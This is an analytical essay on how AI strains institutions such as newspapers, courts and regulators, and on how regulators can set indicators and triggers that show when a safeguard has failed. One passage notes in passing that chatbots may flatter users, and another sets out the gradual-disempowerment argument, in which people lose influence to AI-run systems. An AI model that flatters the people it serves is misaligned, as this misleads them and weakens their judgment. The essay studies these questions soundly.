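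The strongest new checks are on identity. The Ottawa Citizen now accepts opinion articles from new writers only if they live in Ottawa or often spend time there, and agree to meet a journalist and pose for a photograph. This makes it hard again to pass off an invented writer, but it also shuts out honest writers who live elsewhere. Science magazine, which had paid £1,000 to someone impersonating a real journalist, plans to speak to writers by phone and video, although its news editor said this is "probably not a perfect system either". Calling the people quoted in an article might work better. An editor at The Local, a Toronto magazine, exposed a suspicious freelancer by asking people quoted in the freelancer's earlier articles whether they had spoken to the writer, and several said no.

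Press councils have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. IPSO, which regulates most of Britain's national newspapers, requires accuracy however a publisher produces an article. The smaller regulator Impress tells its members to keep human editorial control over AI content. One member, Naked Politics, consulted Impress before removing an article by Blanchard. But a council usually acts only when somebody complains. It has no power over publishers that never joined, and the owner of a site full of invented writers has no reason to join.

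Unions can enforce human checking more directly, by writing it into a contract. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists' union by introducing AI products without the required notice and human oversight. The Sacramento Bee's union is in dispute with McClatchy over the rewriting tool. But union members also want to protect their jobs, which may lead them to oppose even an accurate tool. And the small newspapers that use AI most are probably less likely to have a union.

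Legislators have done less. The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. CNET's 41 faulty articles would probably have qualified for this exemption, since CNET says an editor reviewed each one. In early 2026, New York legislators proposed making news organisations label AI-generated news and have a person review it before publication. Such a law would face a challenge under the same constitutional protection that defeated Florida's law.

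### What AI adds to journalism

Most of what newsrooms do with AI has not been part of the scandals. New York Times reporters have used it to transcribe and search hundreds of hours of leaked recordings, which few newsrooms could afford to have people listen to. Small newspapers could use it to go through the minutes of council meetings that no reporter attends any more. Missing a story about corruption may do more harm than printing a wrong date in a weather report, but nobody keeps a public list of missed stories.

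AI can also do some of the checking. A program that compared every quotation in a draft with the recording or transcript would cost almost nothing to run, and it would have caught the false Poilievre quotation before publication. It couldn't confirm a quotation from an interview that left no record, but it could flag the quotation for an editor to ask about. Newsrooms that used such a program could become more accurate than they were before AI, when overworked editors mostly took quotations on trust.

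Before chatbots appeared, American newspapers had also lost much of their capacity to check articles. Their advertising income fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to less than $10 billion in 2020, and their newsroom staff shrank by 57% between 2008 and 2020. The Sun-Times lost a fifth of its staff to buyouts two months before it printed the reading list. On this view, the main problem is a shortage of staff, which AI merely exposed.

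More editors would probably have stopped the reading list, and they might have stopped Blanchard at Wired. They would help less at Quartz, where more can appear under one byline in a day than several editors could check. The fall in income also gives publishers a stronger reason to use AI. A newspaper that can't afford a reporter to cover the town council may have to choose between an AI-written report that nobody has checked properly and no report at all. Some readers would reasonably prefer the AI-written report, as long as the newspaper told them what it was.

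## The argument that AI undermines institutions as a whole

A newspaper can repair its safeguards one at a time, for example by phoning new writers before it publishes them. Some scholars think such repairs can't save an institution, because an institution also depends on its people in ways that no list of rules captures. If these scholars are right, a court could fix every failed assumption it knew about and still decay.

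### Hartzog and Silbey's premises

The best-known version of this argument is *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), by the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey. By "institution" they mean the norms and values that people share across a field, such as medicine or law. A hospital or a court is an organisation that puts those norms into practice, so a court can keep its building, staff and rulebook while the institution of law weakens.

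Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An institution lasts only while it can adapt to new circumstances and people accept its authority.
2. Both depend on expertise that people pass on to each other, decisions that people can question, and relationships between the people involved.
3. AI weakens the expertise.
4. AI bypasses the points at which people would question a decision.
5. AI isolates people from each other.
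6. The more an institution uses AI, therefore, the less it can adapt and the less people accept it, until it fails.

Hartzog and Silbey think AI weakens expertise whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, employees stop practising their skills and have less to teach their successors. If it is wrong, somebody has to find and correct the mistakes. They cite a survey in which office workers said they put less thought into tasks when they used AI, though people are not very good judges of their own effort.

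They also say that AI "can only look backwards" and rarely produces original ideas. That claim looks weaker now. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026). A mathematician says that OpenAI got the method from hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, but he had been working with AI too. The third premise doesn't depend on the claim about originality, though, because people would probably stop practising even sooner if AI had excellent ideas.

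For the fourth premise, Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 from you based on an AI system's output, but can't explain how the system reached that figure. You can't dispute the reasoning if nobody can tell you what it was. Current chatbots can produce pages of reasons, but those may have little to do with how they reached their answers, so disputing them could be a waste of time.

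Hartzog and Silbey also recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on. They argue that AI can't show this kind of courage because it has no job to lose. A better warning system might have caught the error, and Petrov would not have needed courage. But it would not have helped if a superior had given him a bad order.

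The evidence for isolation is weaker. People who ask a chatbot rather than a colleague get less practice at handling disagreement, especially if the chatbot flatters them. In one study that Hartzog and Silbey cite, 42% of people who received sloppy AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. Sloppy work done without AI would presumably have a similar effect.

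The argument also assumes that institutions will be tempted to use AI where it does damage, since they could instead choose to use it only where it does none. Hartzog and Silbey accept that AI might in theory make a bureaucracy more transparent, if a named person answered for each decision and could verify that the system worked. They doubt that this will happen, because people under pressure take shortcuts. The lawyers who signed unchecked briefs and the editors who approved AI drafts without proper review are examples. But a footnote in Hartzog and Silbey's paper describes law schools that resisted temptation. Legal database companies offered them discounts in return for training students on their products, and the schools responded by building free public collections of the law.

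### How strong the conclusion is

In the abstract of the latest revision, from June 2026, Hartzog and Silbey still say that AI systems "degrade and are likely to destroy" civic institutions, and they call current systems "a death sentence". Their January draft was more conditional in places. There they predicted destruction if organisations adopt AI fully and carelessly and no rules restrain them. They also proposed banning some uses outright, such as facial recognition surveillance, which suggests that they did not consider the destruction certain.

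The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus admires the paper, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he wants the word "Generative" added to its title, because he thinks the critique applies to current methods and not to every possible kind of AI. Hartzog and Silbey do limit the "death sentence" to current systems, but the systems they criticize include non-generative programs that predict crime or filter social media posts.

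According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI does the damage mostly when it works exactly as intended, not when people misuse it. Making models more accurate would therefore not resolve their objection, even if the models never invented citations.

The premises support "degrade" much better than "destroy". They don't establish how much expertise an institution can lose before it fails, or how quickly that expertise is being lost. The main example of destruction is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used AI while it cut American federal agencies in 2025. The people who ran it wanted to cut the agencies anyway, so the example is weak evidence of what AI does to an institution whose leaders want to keep it.

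### Perlman and Horwitz reply

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, which appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they compare AI with courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to be, when real ones often fall well short. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

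Perlman therefore denies that the second premise describes how institutions work now. He also thinks Hartzog and Silbey overstate the harms in the next three premises or leave out the benefits. The example of the immigrants who used chatbots to sue over their stalled applications in Vermont supports his view.

Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". But Perlman's comparison with the present doesn't fully answer an argument about the future. The same AI could help a court serve more people this year and lead it to train fewer of the judges it will need in 20 years.

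Perlman wrote his reply with a lot of help from the chatbot Claude. In June 2026 he shared a law review article that a newer version of Claude had mostly written in under an hour, according to TaxProf Blog's *Perlman* (2026). Whatever the article's quality, law reviews can no longer treat a long, polished manuscript as evidence that its author spent months thinking about the subject.

In April 2026, Paul Horwitz, a law professor at the University of Alabama, reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a website where academics recommend new work. He largely accepts the three charges against AI and calls isolation probably the hardest to dispute. He also agrees that institutions do more than produce rulings or articles, and finds the question "compared to what?" somewhat beside the point.

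Horwitz denies none of the numbered premises, but he questions whether AI is the source of the trouble. He thinks people had stopped respecting institutional roles well before chatbots. In 2020, for example, New York Times reporters protested against the paper's opinion editor, who ran a separate department, and the publisher gave in to them. Horwitz calls AI "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". If he is right, removing AI would not restore the institutions. Hartzog and Silbey say much the same in a footnote, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

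Horwitz also notes that Perlman weighs costs against benefits, whereas Hartzog and Silbey treat the danger as severe enough to call for precaution. Precaution makes more sense if the damage is quick and hard to reverse.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the changes to be slow. They are computer scientists at Princeton, and Hartzog and Silbey rely on their earlier book for the claim that predictive AI uses only past data. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes progress in AI methods from adoption by organisations. Methods can improve suddenly, but organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Electricity had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners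 had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to benefit from it.

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious, partly because regulators insist on safety. They also predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. These predictions contradict the premise about temptation, at least for organisations that suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. When a court makes a mistake, the consequences fall mostly on the people it wrongs.

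Some developments in 2026 fit their view. Very few financial firms in the Bank of England's survey had given an AI agent broad autonomy, and American courts still leave judgments to judges. Three or four years is also too short to refute a prediction about decades.

But the essay is mainly about organisations that decide to adopt AI, and adopting it slowly protects an institution only from the effects of its own use. Federal courts now receive lawsuits that people write with chatbots at home, and a court that banned AI from its own offices would still have to read them.

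Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

- Forecasting: AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026). But a team of ten professionals tied with a team of the ten best programs in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 2026). The professionals had been well ahead in spring 2025. The prediction has survived so far, though only just.
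- Persuasion: Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that donations are a poor test, because people often give willingly. That is fair, but they also thought people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, which now looks wrong.

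Both results weaken the essay's reassurance that people with simple tools will keep up with AI, but they don't show that institutions are adopting AI any faster.

### Institutions that need people's work and consent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a related argument about economies, cultures and states. It concerns power more than skill:

1. These systems give people roughly what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
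2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their work and cooperation.
3. AI could take over most of that work.
4. The systems would then have less reason to give people what they want, and people would have less power to insist on it.
5. The systems would not reliably correct each other. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence the state.
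6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, even if every AI system followed its instructions.

The second half of the second premise is the unusual part. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that no longer needs them to a "rentier state", which gets its money from sources such as oil and can therefore ignore its citizens. Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its people heavily.

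Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the best objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Jedlička points out that every feedback loop in the argument makes things worse. In the argument, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in real history people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. There were signs of this in the American elections of November 2026, when candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and children's use of chatbots (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

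Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. If voters respond to lost jobs by making the state pay everyone an income, they are safer from employers but depend on a state that no longer depends on them for taxes.

Jedlička's objection is convincing against the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline. It is weaker against the premise about dependence, because strikes and refusals work only while somebody needs the people refusing. If both sides are right, opposition can succeed, but it has a better chance while employers and governments still need people.

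### A court where AI does the work

Suppose a tenant wants a $1,500 deposit back. She tells her phone what happened, and an AI agent files a complaint. The landlord's agent answers it, the two agents argue in writing for a few minutes, and a third AI system drafts a ruling with reasons. Lawyers for both sides confirm every citation and sign. A human judge reads and signs the draft, and the loser can appeal to three more human judges. The court follows every written rule. Suppose also that its rulings are right slightly more often than they were before AI.

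The judge signs 200 rulings in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. No rule says how long a judge must think.

| View | What the court has lost | What it may have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail one at a time | A signature that shows a judge considered the case | Nothing to set against this, but the court can repair it |
| Hartzog and Silbey | Judges who learn by deciding, and people who notice when a rule is unjust | Speed, which they think costs too much |
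| Perlman | Perhaps little, compared with a real court | A hearing for a tenant who would otherwise have given up |
| Horwitz | A sense of what a judge is for, if the court still had one | Not his main concern |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Little, if people can inspect the system, reverse its rulings and switch it off | Cheaper and faster rulings |
| Kulveit and colleagues | The state's need for people who could refuse | Efficiency, which could hide the loss |

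None of these writers discusses this court, so the entries apply to it what they say elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a court to take decades to arrive.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing human discretion, which is the easiest loss to miss because it matters only when the law or the government is bad. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to save the thief's life. If a program had valued the goods accurately, more people would have been hanged. Human discretion can also be cruel, as when American juries routinely acquitted white men who had murdered black people.

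Much of what Hartzog and Silbey describe can still be put on a list of assumptions. For example, anyone who relies on a judge's signature assumes that the judge can spot a bad ruling. Appeals and inspections of the AI system depend on the same skill. All three safeguards need people who learned the law by practising it, so they could all fail together. The failure would also come long after its cause. If lawyers typically practise for 20 years before becoming judges, a court that stopped giving beginners real work in 2026 would notice the shortage in about 2046, and would need another 20 years to train replacements.

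People's acceptance of the court is harder to list. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed people in Chicago about the law and found that they cared a great deal about whether the authorities had treated them fairly, as well as whether they had won. The landlord might accept a quick ruling from a machine, or might feel that nobody had listened. A survey could measure that feeling, but adding a rule might not fix it.

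As a partial repair, human judges could decide one case in 20 from the beginning, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's draft. At 40 minutes each, ten cases a day would take 400 minutes, most of a second judge's day. The court would keep some real expertise and could compare the AI's rulings with human ones. But the repair does much less for the problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise, because a government that wanted obedient rulings would have only two judges to replace, compared with about 17 if humans heard all 200 cases this way.

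## How regulators can tell that an assumption has failed

A court that still gave some cases to human judges could compare their rulings with its AI's and notice if the AI's got worse, but few institutions can make a comparison like that. American regulators learned how fast share prices could collapse when it happened, and CNET learned how badly its editors were checking AI drafts after outsiders found the errors. Ordinary statistics could often give an earlier warning if somebody decides beforehand what to count and how high a number would be alarming.

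### Four steps

A regulator could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the facts that the safeguard depends on.
2. For each fact, choose an indicator, which is a measurable quantity that should change if the fact stops being true.
3. Fix a trigger, which is a value of the indicator at which a review must follow.
4. Name the person or body that has to carry out the review, and set a deadline.

Writing down the assumptions is hardest for accidental safeguards, because nobody meant to rely on them. One way to find these safeguards is to ask, for each thing people do in a procedure, what would happen if it took no effort, finished in a second, or left nobody to answer for the result. A court clerk could have asked in 2019 what would happen if a complaint took five minutes to write, without foreseeing ChatGPT.

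Writing down an assumption does little good if nobody checks it. The Law Commission stated its assumption that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by typing mistakes, but nobody had the job of finding out whether this was true of the Post Office's system. Even a yearly count of the sub-postmasters the Post Office was prosecuting might have led someone to ask whether the assumption still held.

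The regulator also needs an indicator of the harm, since an assumption can fail without causing harm. In the federal courts, the number of self-represented cases is a rough indicator of how much effort it takes to sue, and how long cases take is an indicator of the harm. If the number of self-represented cases jumps but cases finish as quickly as before, some other obstacle is probably still preventing the harm.

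Regulators can sometimes test an assumption before anything goes wrong. Suppose a trading firm could survive a loss of $50 million, and its software could lose $10 million a minute, as Knight's did. The staff would have five minutes to stop it. If they need 20 minutes in a surprise drill, the assumption that they have time to step in is already false.

Regulators have to set the trigger before they see the data, because a bad result can always be explained away afterwards. A rise in lawsuits might be due to a recession, a pandemic or one odd court, and each of these explanations has been right at some point. Once the trigger is met, someone has to find out the actual cause.

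Even good statistics can go unused if no named person is responsible for reviewing them. The federal courts began recording which litigants had no lawyer in October 1995, because of concern that their numbers were rising. About 25 years later, Gough and Taylor Poppe wrote in *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* that they knew of nobody who had compiled the yearly figures. The judiciary's 2010 strategic plan, updated in 2015, included measures for self-represented litigants but no check on whether their share was still growing.

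### RAND's method and safety engineering

This procedure is mostly borrowed from "assumption-based planning", which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The Army's long-range plans had relied on the Soviet Union staying much as it was. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that could plausibly fail and would wreck the plan if they did. For each one, they choose "signposts", events or measurements that would show it was failing. They also decide how to keep the assumption true for longer ("shaping") and how to prepare for its failure ("hedging"). A court could shape by charging a higher fee and hedge by training more magistrate judges.

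Safety engineers developed a similar method. The maker of a dangerous system often has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, calls for "safety performance indicators", which each tie a measurement and a threshold to a claim in that argument. One claim might be that the car almost never loses track of a pedestrian it has seen. If the car loses track of pedestrians more often than the threshold allows, the claim is false, even if the car has not hit anyone. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, connected the two traditions in 2015 by proposing that companies derive their warning signs from the assumptions behind a design.

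There is little evidence that either method works. Published accounts of assumption-based planning come mostly from people who developed or used it, and nobody seems to have compared organisations that used it with similar ones that didn't. Safety indicators have a longer record, but some of the best-known evidence is about choosing the wrong one. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. BP had been tracking injuries to individual workers, and the injury rate had been falling. An independent panel later found that the company had mistaken this for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

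The best evidence for fixed triggers comes from surgery. Antoine Duclos and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 40 French surgical departments either to continue as usual or to track their results on control charts, which plot a rate over time and mark the limits of normal variation. The charts are inexpensive, and the departments that used them had about one fewer death or other major complication for every 114 patients. But surgeons know what a complication is and can change how they operate, whereas a regulator is usually watching for a change in what other people do.

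### A trigger for self-represented lawsuits

The share of federal lawsuits with a self-represented party is a good example because the figures go back many years. The courts publish an annual table for the fiscal year ending 30 September. U.S. Courts' *Civil Pro Se And Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* for fiscal 2008 shows that 20,192 of 212,471 non-prisoner cases, or 9.5%, had a self-represented party. Shah and Levy use the same tables but leave out the Northern Florida district.

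| Fiscal year | U.S. Courts, all districts | Shah and Levy, without Northern Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9.5% | |
| 2010 | 10.5% | |
| 2012 | 12.0% | |
| 2014 | 10.3% | |
| 2018 | 11.4% | |
| 2022 | | 11.6% |
| 2023 | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 22.6% | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Eleven yearly figures from before ChatGPT average 10.8%. Ten come from the courts' tables for fiscal 2007 to 2015 and 2018, and the other is Shah and Levy's figure for 2022. The standard deviation of the eleven figures, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is 0.7 percentage points. Control charts commonly set the limit three standard deviations from the average, which here gives a trigger of 13%.

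In Shah and Levy's series, the share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, so the trigger would first have fired for fiscal 2024. The courts published the fiscal 2024 table in January 2025, just over two years after ChatGPT's release.

The published totals would have been more confusing for an official to rely on. U.S. Courts counted 39,408 self-represented cases in fiscal 2023, or 13.6%, so the trigger would have fired a year earlier because of filings in Northern Florida. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District* (2025) lists 54,675 such cases for fiscal 2024, about 23,000 more than Shah and Levy counted. The distortion was even worse in fiscal 2020, when Northern Florida recorded 196,000 self-represented filings, over eight times the usual total for the whole country. The district was then handling a huge group of lawsuits over military earplugs, which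 probably explains most of those filings. By fiscal 2025 it added very little to the totals, and the U.S. Courts count differs from Shah and Levy's by only about 300 cases.

Researchers can reasonably exclude a district after seeing its figures, but a regulator could use the same reasoning to ignore a real warning. A better indicator would be one that a single district can't distort, such as the number of districts with more self-represented cases than in any year before AI. In fiscal 2025, all but 14 of the 94 districts matched or exceeded their pre-AI peak.

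Yearly figures also delay the trigger. Suppose the share is 11% and starts to rise by 3 points a year, about the rate Cohen-Sasson found after ChatGPT. It passes 13% after eight months. But the first year's average is 12.5%, so the trigger doesn't fire until the second year's average of 15.5% is published, about 27 months after the rise began. If the courts published quarterly figures three months after each quarter, the trigger would fire after 15 months. Quarterly figures vary more, so a cautious regulator might wait for two high quarters in a row, which would take 18 months. A yearly figure also understates the current level of a fast-rising share. Cohen-Sasson's quarterly series averaged 19.6% over its last four quarters but had reached 22.3% in the final one.

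A trigger in January 2025 would have started a review that would probably have found little wrong. Self-represented cases were finishing as quickly as before the pandemic, and the sharp increase in paperwork per case had not begun. The sensible decision would have been to keep watching and start measuring the paperwork, which would still have been better than learning about the rise from two doctoral students in March 2026.

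### The rise between 2008 and 2012

Georgetown Law says that self-represented filings rose 42% during the Great Recession, increasing their share from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. U.S. Courts' tables also show a rise, but a smaller one, to 26,859 self-represented cases in fiscal 2012, which was 33% more than in 2008 and 12.0% of the total. U.S. Courts reported that the share had fallen back to 10.3% by fiscal 2014.

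Shah and Levy write that the recession left the share "notably unperturbed". That is too strong, because the share rose by a quarter in four years. Gough and Taylor Poppe conclude, more fairly, that it did not rise dramatically between 1999 and 2018.

A regulator who forgot the recession could easily set the trigger too low. The share was 11.4% in fiscal 2018, according to U.S. Courts. A regulator who took that as the top of the normal range might have set the trigger at 11.5%.

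| Trigger | Alarms before ChatGPT | First alarm after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Fiscal 2012 and 2022, and perhaps other years | Fiscal 2024, known in January 2025 |
| 13% | None | Fiscal 2024, known in January 2025 |
| 15% | None | Fiscal 2025, known about a year later |

The alarm for fiscal 2022 would have been especially misleading. The figures would have come out in early 2023, when ChatGPT was being widely discussed, but they covered a year that ended two months before its release. The lower trigger would also have given no earlier warning, since the share was below 11.5% in fiscal 2023 and then jumped past 13%. With quarterly figures, the warning might have come a few months earlier.

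Someone who accepted Georgetown Law's 14% might set the trigger at 15% to be safe, but on the lower of the two series that Shah and Levy use, that trigger would be reached a year late. Georgetown's figure probably comes from the higher series, the Federal Judicial Center's, which gives 14.1% for fiscal 2022, 14.9% for 2023 and 17.1% for 2024. A 15% trigger applied to that series would have been reached in fiscal 2024. A limit based on one series therefore can't be used to judge figures from another.

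The number of cases without lawyers would have been an earlier but weaker warning sign than their share. The number reached 27,370 in fiscal 2023, slightly above the recession peak, but the share stayed flat because cases with lawyers also rose that year.

Regulators would benefit from an indicator that recessions don't affect. A recession may push more people into court without a lawyer, but there is no obvious reason it would make each of them file more documents. In the types of case where people often sued for themselves before AI, the number of entries in the court's log per self-represented case rose from 16.4 to 24.3 by the second quarter of 2025. In other types, it barely changed, from 19.0 to 19.2. This points to easier drafting with AI much more clearly than the share of self-represented cases does. But the rise only began in 2025, so it could not have raised the alarm earlier,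 only confirmed it.

All these figures concern people without lawyers, but companies can use AI too. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that state courts received 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million the year before, mainly because of contract disputes. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators can't be sure whether AI is responsible. Georgetown Law points to evidence that companies are using it to file debt collection lawsuits in bulk. If so, the assumption that suing takes effort has failed for companies as well, even though their lawsuits would lower the share of plaintiffs without lawyers.

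### Detecting AI text

Regulators can check more directly whether complaints have become easy to write by looking for AI text in them. *Detection Objection*, a Stanford study, tried this in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported in November 2026 that almost none of the complaints from 2022 showed signs of AI-assisted drafting, but more than a third of those examined from Santa Clara, California, in 2026 did.

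They also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. A regulator who could choose the settings after seeing the results could report almost any figure in that range. Legal writing is hard for detectors to classify because it uses a narrow vocabulary and standard phrases, whether a person or an AI writes it.

To choose the settings, you need documents whose origin you know. People almost certainly wrote the complaints filed before ChatGPT. For AI documents, the Stanford team used Charlotin's database of court filings with invented citations, since people rarely invent cases by hand. The team combined these filings with human-written documents in a test set called PhantomDocket, and estimated how many new complaints resembled the filings with invented cases more than they resembled the older complaints.

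The estimate is probably too low, as the researchers intended. Someone who files an invented citation has usually not edited the chatbot's draft much, so careful users' filings will look less like the test cases. The estimate could be too high if human legal writing has changed since 2022 for other reasons, such as people starting to imitate the chatbots they read every day.

Once you know how often a detector is wrong, you can correct for it. Suppose that t is the true share of AI complaints, d is the share of AI complaints that the detector catches, and f is the share of human complaints that it flags by mistake. It will flag d × t + f × (1 − t) of all complaints. Solving for t gives

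true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 18% of complaints in early 2026. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% and its detection rate is 90%, the true share is 0.179 / 0.899, or about 20%. If those rates are 10% and 70%, the true share is 0.08 / 0.60, or about 13%.

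A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how many complaints are AI-written but not accurate enough to treat individuals fairly. At the worse pair of rates, it flags 18 of every 100 complaints, but only about nine of those are AI-written. The regulator can subtract the other nine from the total flagged without knowing which they are, but a judge who punished everyone the detector flagged would be wrong about half the time.

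Shah and Levy tested the detector Pangram on 800 older complaints and found that it very rarely mistakes human-written legal text for AI text. The test couldn't show how much AI text Pangram catches, because none of those complaints should have contained any. For that, they relied on Jabarian and Imas (2025). *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* found that Pangram missed almost nothing, but tested it only on news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review. The Stanford team reports that Pangram and another detector either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning. If Pangram caught only half of the AI-written federal complaints, the true share would be about 36%, roughly the same as in Santa Clara.

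The 18% is also uncertain because of chance. It comes from 36 of 200 complaints, and a sample of that size is consistent with a rate of about 13% to 24%. To set a trigger based on this indicator, a regulator would need a larger sample, the same detector with the same settings every year, and a new set of documents of known origin whenever a new chatbot came into wide use.

### Surveys, incidents and records

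Public statistics can't show whether a person still approves each step that an AI agent takes, because this happens inside a firm. The simplest way for a regulator to find out is to ask, as the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority did in their survey of financial firms. But managers may not know what their staff use or what a supplier has built into its software. They also tend to describe the procedure and leave out how carefully people follow it. In 2022, for example, CNET would have told a regulator that an editor reviewed every AI article, but that answer would not have shown how thorough the reviews were.

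Incident reports, such as those in Charlotin's database, are better evidence that a check has become a formality, because each one records a case where the check failed. But the database contains only the errors that somebody caught, so the count rises both when lawyers make more mistakes and when their opponents start looking harder for them.

A random audit avoids this. A court could take 1,000 briefs at random each year and have a program look up every citation. If five of the briefs cited invented cases, the true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.2%. That would be the first real estimate of how often lawyers sign briefs that cite invented cases, and it would cost very little. The sample is too small to detect moderate changes, though. A rise from five to ten could easily be luck, whereas a rise from 25 to 50 in a sample of 5,000 almost certainly wouldn't be. The 2025 audit of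 American newspapers used much the same approach.

For laws that depend on intent, the most useful evidence is in companies' records. On 3 December 2026 the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed an AI system to do, what decisions and warnings followed, and what the system did. Prosecutors should also ask whether people independent of the project could reconstruct an agent's actions across several companies' systems, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). Blanche mentioned "zero data retention", an arrangement in which an AI provider doesn't store what users type or what the system answers. Prosecutors should ask whether choosing it was reasonable, given the risks of the work.

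The memorandum creates no new duties and doesn't change what counts as a crime. An AI system's unexpected behaviour isn't enough to make its owner a criminal. The memorandum puts pressure on companies indirectly, because prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide how to treat it. A company might still prefer to keep no records, since records can also prove that somebody knew. Others may delete records to comply with privacy laws, and Robinson notes that it isn't yet clear how prosecutors will treat that.

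Such records could show whether the assumption about intent is failing, but only if someone counts the cases in which prosecutors find real damage and complete records but nobody who intended the damage or knew about it. Those investigations would end without charges or publicity. The Justice Department could publish how many cases it closes for this reason. That number would be a far better indicator than the number of convictions, which would fall if programs took over the wrongdoing. It would still leave out companies that nobody suspected.

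Regulators can also search for patterns themselves, without needing anyone to confess. German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the federal cartel office since 2013, and Assad and colleagues used these data for their study of pricing software. The cartel office could run a program on the same data to look for pairs of stations where one always punishes the other's price cuts. In the United States, brokers' own regulator, FINRA, already uses machine learning to search trading records for signs of manipulation.

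However, a pattern doesn't show what caused it, and the program can search only the data that the regulator collects. If a bank and its supervisor both use the same model, they will tend to miss the same risks.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of firms | Whether people still approve what AI does, and so have time to stop it | Use that managers don't know about, and approval without real checking |
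| Incident reports | Statements that nobody checked | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Random audits | How often checking fails | Rare disasters such as market crashes |
| Company records | Whether anyone intended or knew about a harm | Companies that nobody investigates |
| Regulators' own AI | Patterns across many firms, such as punishment of price cuts | The reason for the pattern |

None of these shows much about whether newspapers still depend on readers who notice errors. The best indicators would be publishers' figures on subscriptions, cancellations after corrections, and visits from AI assistants. Publishers treat most of these figures as business secrets, and many countries have good reasons for not giving the government power to demand them.

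### How indicators go wrong

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to control people. If courts began to reject complaints that a detector flagged, plaintiffs would run their drafts through "humanizer" programs, which rewrite AI text to look human. The share of complaints flagged would fall while the use of AI stayed the same. When Jabarian and Imas tested the detector Pangram, it still caught text that one such program had rewritten, but they expect a continuing arms race and recommend regular public audits of detectors. Keeping the indicator separate from punishment would also give people less reason to evade it.

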